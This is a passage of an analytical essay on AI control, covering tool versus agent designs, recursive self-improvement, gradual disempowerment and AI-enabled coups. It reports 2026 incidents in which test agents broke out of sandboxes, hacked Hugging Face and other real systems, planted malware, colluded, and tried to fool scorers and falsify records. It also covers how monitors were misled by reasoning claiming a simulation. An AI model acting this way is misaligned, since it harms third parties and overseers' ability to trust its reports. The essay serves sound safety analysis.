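The column for services is reassuring mainly because people keep the last two steps, selecting changes and deploying them. But the company could build a tool for each of those steps too. The research would then run without people, even though each tool still had a bounded task.

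### Routine automation and the closed loop

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is trying to establish when automated research becomes something more dangerous. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. The definition in the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* requires that an AI system be able to improve its own design, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and that the improved version then make further improvements.

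By this definition, using AlphaEvolve to schedule jobs in a data centre is routine automation. If AlphaEvolve found a training method that produced a better Gemini, which then powered AlphaEvolve's next search, that would be closer to a closed loop.

The American definition doesn't mention people, but the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published in November 2026 gives a common usage in which recursive self-improvement means full automation with no human intervention. A company whose staff approved every change could have a closed loop under the American definition but not under the British one. The American definition is better for spotting progress that feeds on itself, and the British one for spotting the loss of oversight.

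The Institute for Security and Technology expects recursive self-improvement to arrive gradually, through improvements to models, their tools and the ways developers connect them. It also finds no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. If self-improvement does arrive gradually, testing each tool separately could miss it, because it depends on how the tools work together.

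The Huxiu commentary suggests matching the rules to how much of the loop AI carries out:

- Ordinary help with research needs no extra limits.
- Systems that optimise towards a fixed goal should run in isolation and keep logs.
- Systems that propose their own hypotheses or change their own structure should have limited resources and undergo outside testing.
- Systems that do most of the research should need a special licence and continuous audits.
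- Nobody should develop a complete loop without supervision.

It also recommends splitting up the loop so that no system both makes a change and evaluates it, and requiring human approval of every major change. These rules seem sensible and would apply to both agents and services. But approval keeps the loop open only if the people giving it can understand the change and are free to refuse.

### Whether agents win anyway

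Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that companies won't settle for tools that only give information. Such a tool has to wait for a person to act on its output, so an agent is worth more to a business. In Branwen's view, an agent can also be more intelligent, because it can learn how to learn, for instance by choosing which examples to study. Branwen claims more generally that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, so a system that learns by acting will outperform one that only predicts.

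*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that engineers can't make an AI a docile tool just by wanting one, and that training a system to solve harder problems tends to make it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped a test environment to fix a broken test.

Branwen's commercial prediction has held up well, since AI companies now use agents for much of their own research and sell them to the public. The claim about intelligence is less certain, because much of what today's models know comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text. A system can also choose its training examples without internet access or control of a company's computers. Some steps in research may need some of an agent's abilities, without the whole process needing a single agent that has them all.

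Drexler's position is compatible with agents becoming common. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The services model shows that companies could get recursive improvement without handing the whole process to an agent. Whether they do depends on how much they would give up by not using one, and on how much pressure they face from competitors.

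### Turning tools back into agents

Several tools can also act together as an agent. One service might plan experiments, another write the code, a third score the results and a fourth request more computing power when scores improve. None would have a goal beyond its own step, but together they would pursue better scores for months and acquire resources along the way. Drexler could reply that people can cap each service's budget and read the messages between services, which is easier than reading a single agent's thoughts. Both are advantages as long as the messages are few enough to read and nobody keeps raising the caps.

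Bounding a task doesn't guarantee good behaviour within it. The agents that Chen and colleagues used for safety research had a narrow task and a time limit, much like Drexler's services, and some still cheated. But the bounds limited what the cheating could achieve.

A predictor is even easier to convert into an agent. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, a user could ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program that repeats these steps turns the predictor into an agent, and a user might write one without intending to create an agent.

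The predictor's own advice could also lead its owner to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool asked to find the best plan using all of its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. It could then recommend this in an honest answer to an ordinary question.

In the forum discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one participant imagines an AI that writes whatever report will most reliably get rid of a patient's disease. The AI predicts that a sufficiently terrifying report will lead to the patient's death, which would also get rid of the disease. Another participant replies that this system is already behaving like an agent because it chooses its words for their effect. They say a tool would find the answer first and decide separately how to present it. But they admit that the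 more exactly they define a tool, the less sure they are that nearly all powerful AI systems will be tools.

Bengio and colleagues propose several defences against converting Scientist AI into an agent. It would keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next. A second copy would judge whether an answer was too dangerous to release. Users could also phrase a question as if nobody would ever read the answer, which removes the incentive to influence the reader. These measures work against accidents and outsiders who can only send questions. They wouldn't stop the company that owns the system, since it could store the answers in its own software and switch off the second copy. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures aren't enough and also call for laws and international treaties.

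The objection therefore shows that a predictor can be unsafe, depending on what people do with it. But it is still consistent with the more modest claim that building an agent would be a choice, made in software that other people can inspect. By contrast, today's training methods can produce unwanted goals that nobody chose.

### The price in lost output

There is little evidence about how much research a company would lose by not using autonomous agents. Bengio and colleagues haven't compared Scientist AI with agents on research tasks. They also want to train it from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model, which would probably be expensive.

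More is known about how keeping people in the process can limit the gains from automation. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report from October 2026 on a study of coding agents. The agents produced more code, but companies didn't finish more software because human review couldn't keep up. If AI research works the same way, a company that insists on human review could lose much of the benefit of automation. But the study concerns ordinary software, and a research team can discard most of its failed experiments without reviewing the code line by line.

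The time that human approval takes also depends on which actions people have to approve. If an agent takes 500 actions during an experiment and a person needs two minutes to check each one, approval takes nearly 17 hours. If a reliable guardrail refers only 2% of the actions to a person, it takes 20 minutes. So a system like Scientist AI might be most valuable as a way to make overseeing agents faster, even if it never replaces them. The guardrail saves no time if it raises too many false alarms, and it is dangerous if it misses the actions that matter.

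At least one large developer has said it would accept some loss of capability to keep humans in control. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed this code would not have escaped its test environment to get a better score.

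Microsoft isn't proposing to give up agents, so its code is less restrictive than Drexler's or Bengio's designs. Under the code, a model should leave work unfinished if finishing it would compromise human control, but training a model to obey such a rule reliably is itself an alignment problem. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody can yet measure how much work would go unfinished under the policy.

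## The case that obedient AI could still end human control

Solving misalignment would remove most of the danger of AI seizing power. But even if every model followed Microsoft's draft code perfectly, people could still hand power over to AI, or a few people could use obedient AI to take power from everyone else.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees this. People steer institutions on purpose when they vote or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because institutions need their work. A government that ruined its citizens' health would soon run short of workers, taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society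 has ever been without it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Large institutions broadly serve people, but not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them and partly because they depend on human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
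5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. People may end up permanently unable to command resources or influence what happens.

Most people get their share of the economy through wages, and their spending influences what companies make. If AI does the work, they lose the wages and much of that influence. The loss could be relative, with people growing richer while they direct a shrinking share of the economy, or absolute, with people struggling to meet basic needs. As an invented example of a relative loss, suppose people direct $100 of spending for every $10 that AI systems direct. If people's spending grows by 3% a year and AI systems' spending grows by 30%, people will be about 80% richer after 20 years, but their share of all spending will have fallen from 91% to 9%.

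Culture depends on people to practise it and pass it on, so a custom that stopped its followers from working or raising children would tend to die out with them. This limit on harmful customs weakens once AI produces much of what people read and watch, and does the work even when people can't.

Governments need people to pay taxes, run the administration and serve as soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and have less reason to answer to citizens they barely tax. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. Some regimes have fallen because soldiers refused orders, and an obedient AI security force would not refuse.

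When one of these spheres fails people, they usually turn to another. Workers with falling wages can vote for higher taxes on their employers, and newspapers can expose a government that ignores its voters. Kulveit and colleagues expect these remedies to weaken together. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying and media. A government that depends on those companies will hesitate to restrain them, and voters who get their news from AI may not object.

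Humans could lose control without any AI system misbehaving. For example, a company asks its AI to cut costs, and the AI recommends dismissing staff. A trade association asks another system to draft a favourable amendment to a tax law. An official with 300 pages to read by morning asks for a summary and gets an accurate one. Each user gets what they asked for, while the dismissed staff lose a little more influence.

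People would lose a real source of protection if their work stopped mattering, but it's less clear how much they need it. Rich democracies look after many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners. But pensioners vote in large numbers and have working relatives who would object if a government mistreated them. Nobody knows whether votes, laws and ordinary sympathy would be enough to protect people in a country where hardly anyone's work mattered.

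### The argument from inferiority

A simpler argument requires no theory of institutions. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets it out as follows ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give most decisions to AI wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to take other decisions too, by manipulating the situation.
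4. If AI makes most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. A future that people don't control will be bad by human standards.

Obedient systems wouldn't do what the third step describes, but the argument can hold without that step. "Better" can also mean cheaper or faster. If automated cars become safe enough, for example, human driving may become a disadvantage and then become rare, even if some people still drive well.

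AI Impacts also gives the main counterargument, which is that people already own software far better than they are at its task, and it hasn't disempowered them. A driver who lets a navigation app choose every turn still chooses the destination. Chin and colleagues observe that losing control at a lower level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. The fourth step is therefore the doubtful one. It holds if people delegate the choice of goals as well as the means, or if they can no longer tell whether the means serve their goals.

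Dependence on advice could bring people to that point. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who consults an AI adviser, and measures the person's loss of power at time *t* as

loss = value the person could have secured alone at the start − value the person can expect to secure at time *t*

Both values use the person's original goals. If someone could have secured 100 alone but can expect only 70 after years of following advice, the loss is 30, even though their goals haven't changed. A benevolent adviser offsets some of the loss and may leave the person better off overall. Because the model is purely mathematical, it shows that this kind of loss is possible, but not how common it is.

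### A few people with a large AI workforce

So far nobody has tried to take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what happens if somebody does. A coup normally requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI could do their work instead, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this might help a small group:

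- Political or military leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- People who build AI systems give them secret loyalties, which tests fail to reveal and which take effect once an army or government depends on the systems.
- A few insiders keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

The AI is obedient in each case, but it obeys the wrong people.

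Automated research puts the leaders of an AI company in a good position to try to give a model secret loyalties. Human researchers can check their managers by refusing an order, resigning or talking to a regulator. Suppose that each person who knows of the plan has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 98%. If 10 people know, it is about 18%. Those 10 could direct an AI workforce that does as much research as many thousands of people.

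A company could get into this position without any such plan, because AI researchers are cheaper than human ones and people slow the work down. The company would then also be easier for someone else to take over, because an official or a rogue executive would need far fewer people to cooperate.

A company could replace some of the lost checks by having some AI agents audit the work of others and report illegal orders to its board. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against such misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access for several parties to the most advanced systems. But whoever controls the training can also remove these checks, so people outside the group need to be able to see what it is doing, which is one reason to want outside assessors and reporting laws.

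### Whether control by a few counts

If a small group ran the world through obedient AI, this would not be a loss of control under the Singapore definition, but everyone else would be disempowered. Both descriptions are correct under Chin and colleagues' account of control.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) measures human influence on a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong influence, but acknowledges that the scale doesn't show how that influence is distributed among people. The paper also says that concentrated power is not enough to disempower people permanently. They must also have no realistic way to restore their influence. Past dictatorships have ended when the dictator died or the army changed sides. Both endings would be less likely if AI obeyed the dictator's chosen successor and the army couldn't change sides.

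The two descriptions differ in what would break the link between research gains and risk. If control by a few people is enough, making AI reliably obedient solves the problem. If control has to belong to people in general, greater obedience can increase the risk, because a system that refused to help with a coup would make one harder to carry out. Developers would then have to decide whose orders a system should follow, and which orders it should refuse from anyone.

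The second standard seems closer to what most people mean when they worry about humans losing control. But it makes the question partly political, so better alignment research alone can't answer it.

### What automated research adds

Gradual disempowerment and the argument from inferiority apply to capable AI however it is built. Even if human researchers took 50 years to build systems that could replace most workers, institutions would still stop needing those workers. Automated research makes this happen sooner and adds some dangers that come from how the research is done.

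Faster research magnifies a lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals and all of them begin to work five times as fast. If the company is still six months ahead, its lead now equals two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Its systems might then be far better than those of any competitor or government. Voters and legislators would also have less time to respond.

A company can use its best systems internally before the public knows they exist, with few staff who might object. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy would delay gradual disempowerment but would hardly hinder a small group inside the company.

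The part of this case specific to automated research is mostly about the concentration of power. A company could reduce that danger without losing much research speed, for instance by keeping more people informed than the work requires. It would have to pay more in salaries and give up some secrecy, and its leaders would have to accept a limit on their own power.

### Ownership, votes and the way back

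Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, finds the gradual version less convincing. In the rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people will stop earning wages but some will still own the companies and chips, so income will go to human owners. AI systems that earned wages might have little to save, because people could easily make more of them and competition would push their pay down towards the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson expects extreme inequality but doesn't expect everyone to be disempowered.

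*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* gives the example of landowning aristocrats. They entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, at a time when factories and railways needed huge investments. Within one or two centuries they were minor players, because the new kinds of capital grew much faster than the value of farmland and industrialists who had started with less overtook them. People who own today's assets could likewise fail to own whatever matters most in an AI economy. The example is a good warning to present owners, but it doesn't show that owners can lose control to their own machines, because the aristocrats lost to other people.

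Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or benefits has nothing to fall back on if the government stops honouring their claim.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that people could use their votes to prevent gradual disempowerment. For example, they could forbid AI in critical sectors, or let AI-run companies grow only as they prove trustworthy. They could also require developers to train systems in different ways, so that the systems don't all share the same goals.

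Formal power can outlast real influence, however. The British government still collects taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how it spends them. Kings noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament's forces, and Parliament's supporters then had him executed. People losing power to AI might also notice and try to keep it. They would have the advantage that obedient machines don't fight back, although other people might use obedient machines against them.

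Davidson expects AI to help people defend their interests. If developers have solved alignment, leaders can ask a truthful AI adviser whether their policies will end in disaster. Only a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies, and Davidson doubts they would compete so fiercely that they all lost control. But political leaders often ignore good advice today, and doing so can help them compete. A government's AI might also serve the institution faithfully while the minister nominally in charge signs whatever it produces.

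Much of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misalignment or end with power in a few people's hands. An assistant that flatters its user and makes money as instructed, but doesn't mention that the user is losing influence, is obedient in the ordinary sense, though Davidson would regard it as somewhat misaligned. On that stricter standard, Davidson informally guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The distinction between obedience and alignment is useful because following instructions is a much lower standard than looking after someone's interests.

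Davidson also asks whether a handover would be bad, since aligned AI might govern better than people, who can be selfish and incompetent. Davidson compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a 10-year-old. In a similar comparison by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which AI Impacts quotes, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and needs an adult to run it, but can't tell from interviews and trial periods which adult to trust. So even if people would benefit from handing control to AI, they might not be able to tell which AI to trust with it.

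The remaining objection is that people could take the work back from AI. Davidson notes that gradual problems give people time to understand them and respond, with AI's help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the political movements, conflicts and changes of mind that have often redirected technology. This is a fair criticism of Kulveit and colleagues' account, which contains little about organised resistance. But Jedlička also expects such conflict to be disruptive, so resistance might prevent disempowerment and still do considerable harm.

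Resistance can succeed only if people are still able to do the work themselves. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutions that lose 9% of a capacity each year through disuse. At that rate, 39% would be left after ten years. The paper also tests rates from 2% to 15%, which would leave between 82% and 20%. The range is wide because the figures come from research on other kinds of skill and memory loss, and nobody has measured how quickly a government loses the ability to govern.

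### Early evidence from AI use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Using a tool that protects users' privacy, they rated whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over actions that involve the user's values. They didn't count every lost skill as disempowerment, since someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to live as they wish.

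The most common severe problem, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about subjects such as relationships and health. Some users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and appeared to send what Claude wrote. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Two other findings are more worrying. Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. In the most plausible version of gradual disempowerment that Davidson could construct, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks. The ratings suggest that this preference already exists, and training models on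 users' approval could strengthen it.

Sharma and colleagues caution that the rise might reflect a change in who sends feedback. They could usually see only the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Two members of the team, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study links the two ideas. Before AI replaces people, people will compete with teams of humans and AI. If the humans in those teams defer too much, the teams could win business while producing work that reflects nobody's values. The study makes this concern reasonable but doesn't test it, because it observed individuals, not companies or governments.

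There is less evidence about workplaces. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) mentions an MIT study of more than 20 companies, in which employees moved into supervisory roles. These employees may be keeping authority while AI does the labour, or they may have taken the first step towards leaving the work altogether. To tell the difference, Kulveit and colleagues would track, for example, how many corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Those figures would show how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take the work back. To find that out, an institution would have to switch off its AI for a while and try.

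## Do more capable models become harder to control?

Yudkowsky and Soares think every existing safeguard would fail against a superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary engineering to keep capable systems under control. Nobody can yet test a superintelligence, but models have become much more capable over the past year, and their developers have recorded a good deal about how they behave.

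Control has four parts that researchers can measure separately:

- how often a model misbehaves
- how much harm a single lapse can do
- how likely people or automated monitors are to notice it
- how well developers can predict when and how the model will fail

These can move in opposite directions. Better training may make lapses rarer, but people then trust the model with harder work and wider access, so each lapse can do more damage. For a given number of tasks,

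harm that gets through = number of lapses × harm per lapse × share of lapses that monitors miss

Suppose a hypothetical older model misbehaves in 80 of every 1,000 tasks, does one unit of harm each time, and escapes notice in 20% of those cases. It does 16 units of undetected harm. A newer model misbehaves in only 8 tasks, but it does ten units of harm each time and escapes notice in 40% of cases, for a total of 32 units. The newer model does twice as much undetected harm even though it misbehaves a tenth as often. This calculation leaves out predictability, but without it developers can't estimate the other figures before they deploy a model.

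Anthropic described a similar split in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It reported a "striking leap" in the model's test scores over the previous leading model. *Section 4a*, which summarizes part of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests of a new model), quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin". The card also said that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk so far, because its lapses, though rarer, could do more harm.

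### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to find out how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a secret piece of data called the "flag". OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed-off environment. The test's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the target programs, the specified flaw can't be used to obtain the flag, which means many agents had an impossible task.

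*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that agents given impossible tasks had looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. In under a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

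Within hours, the agents could work out the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. So hundreds of them spent days on joint projects to fool the scorer, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. In one of these projects, agents got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI reports that they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

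OpenAI regards the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Wijk and colleagues are more specific, concluding that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it, and were less interested in stealing answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and against the rules, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least 20% of the agents in the data showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% did so in small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

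The incident modestly supports instrumental convergence, since the agents acquired access and allies to pursue a goal as narrow as a test score. Wijk and colleagues did not find agents seeking power for its own sake.

People also missed warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI blocked the weakness they had used and resumed testing on July 7. It detected suspicious activity from the new run only on July 19, six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out. OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how agents behave under normal safeguards, but it shows that a company may leave those safeguards off while testing its most capable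 models.

Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how training produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They couldn't question the unreleased research model that powered about 95% of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, powered the other 5%, and they had to use it to read most of the transcripts. They didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

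### Similar failures at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models were told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe.

In July, Anthropic called three of these incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September. The review faults the models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and for recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish the task even when this could do harm.

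The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which put malicious software into a public library that programmers download from. Fifteen systems installed it. Researchers later tested whether the model really believed it was in a simulation by restarting it from points partway through the incident and changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to think the systems were real.

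Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but mistakenly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead far less often. An operator could probably have stopped Opus 4.7 with clearer instructions, but Mythos 5 would have been harder to stop.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and some tried to alter records. But both companies attribute the harm to models pursuing an assigned task too aggressively. This is easier to correct than a hidden long-term aim because developers can remove the impossible tasks and faulty scoring that provoke it.

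Unsanctioned behaviour by AI models won't be trivial to correct. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

### Misbehaviour across releases

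For the September review, Anthropic turned parts of these incidents into simulated tests and ran eight of its released models through them. In one test, a security task had no solution within the rules, and the researchers counted runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. In another, the model couldn't finish ordinary technical work without crossing the boundary of its sealed environment, and the researchers counted attempts to cross it.

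| Model | Severely harmful act | Attempt to leave the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Misbehaviour does not always rise with capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model equals or exceeds Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, yet committed severely harmful acts well under half as often and never tried to leave its environment. This is good evidence that a developer can make a model more capable and better behaved at once. It doesn't show steady improvement, because Mythos 5.1 still committed severely harmful acts more often than Opus 4.6, a much weaker model.

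The percentages probably overstate how often the models would do such things in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke them. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was fake.

Anthropic also scored the models for biased reasoning in 12 scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models averaged between about 4.5 and 6, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. The company had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so the improvement seems to be a side effect of other changes in training. Safety training is more useful if it also improves behaviour that developers aren't measuring than if it fixes only the faults they know about.

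Over the same period, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in earlier assessments to "low" in the Mythos 5.1 card. The company attributes the change to its greater uncertainty after the incidents. In November it released Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) judged substantially better than the previous version on tasks with checkable results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that model's card, reports that the risk rating was still low and tentatively agrees with it. But the scale has so few levels that the risk could have changed considerably without changing the rating.

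### The effect of training for reward

Much of a model's skill as an agent comes from reinforcement learning. If the scoring in that training is faulty, the model can learn reward hacking, getting a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Anthropic tested how far this habit can spread by building a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight released models carried out the attack. But researchers also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking, and it carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

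That model learned from tasks designed to go wrong. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) studies a more ordinary training run to find out whether models come to care about what the grader rewards rather than what users want. The two are hard to separate because graders usually reward what users want. If a model learns that its grader prefers a certain style of code and starts to use that style, it may be seeking reward, or it may assume that users like the style too.

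The researchers separated the two motives by changing the model's beliefs. They trained it on invented documents in which the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another, then observed whose wishes it followed. They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. So at least in this run, training that made the model better at its tasks also made it more inclined to please the grader at the expense of users or developers.

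*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical account of why such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. A trick that works in one environment out of a hundred adds little to the total score, but a habit of working out what the scorer rewards can raise the score in all of them. If the prediction is right, this is a problem for automated research, because developers want research agents that can handle varied work.

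Safety training can make models less likely to cheat. Anthropic checked five of its models at early, middle and late stages of reinforcement learning. It found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, and the rate stayed flat or fell as training went on. In a separate test, adding more alignment tasks reduced biased reasoning. Together, these findings suggest that models become more likely to cheat if developers train them only for results, but that developers can counteract this. How much they can counteract it in much stronger models is still unknown.

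### Harm per lapse

A badly behaved system does little damage if it is incompetent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the agents they used internally, including their most capable models, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one.

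*Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) also gives a calmer reading. David Rein, who looked for weaknesses from inside Anthropic, found overly broad permissions, unmonitored computing jobs and monitors that were trivial to fool. But the models were very bad at key parts of the process, so they couldn't do meaningful damage for now.

A model's incompetence limits the harm it can do, and capability research removes that limit. By July, OpenAI's agents could keep up an attack on another company for days. They weren't a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started them, but they had many of the skills that one would need. Wijk and colleagues also believe the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. The harm from a lapse in control therefore depends partly on how many agents can find each other, which testing a single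 agent won't reveal.

Developers can limit the damage by restricting a model's access, without making the model less skilled. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Greater capability raises the harm from each lapse only if the model's access stays the same or grows.

### Detection

Companies increasingly use AI models to monitor other models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes an experiment in which an agent tried to complete a second task alongside its assigned one. Another model reviewed the agent's actions and flagged anything suspicious. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative capability of the two models.

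So detection needn't get worse as models improve, provided that monitors improve at the same rate. This is difficult for a company's strongest model, because the company has no stronger model to monitor it. The company could use a copy of the same model, but OpenAI's agents were inclined to help their peers, which would be dangerous in a monitor.

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents in its September review. One monitor, which checks records after the fact for sabotage and unusual recklessness, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which had led the monitor to classify its actions as causing no real harm.

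Written reasoning is also one of the best tools for understanding a model. Wijk and colleagues used it to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and noticed that the agents made little effort to disguise it. In Anthropic's incident with its unreleased research model, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't noticed it and written about it. Reasoning can therefore help or mislead a monitor, so it would be sensible to run one monitor that reads it and another that doesn't.

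There are early signs that models' reasoning is becoming harder to read. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Fable*, a critical commentary, highlights passages on this in the system card for Claude Fable 5. The model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of Anthropic's other recent models, and in one training example it turned into rows of skull symbols. The model could also leave a specific word out of its reasoning when told to. A skilled reader can work around strange vocabulary, but a model that controls what it writes in its reasoning could, in principle, hide a plan there.

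Other monitors did better than reviews of transcripts after the fact. Anthropic's newer system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A filter in its coding product would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, whose attack looked much like a normal exercise. But Anthropic tested all its monitors on incidents it already knew about, which tends to overstate how well they will catch new ones.

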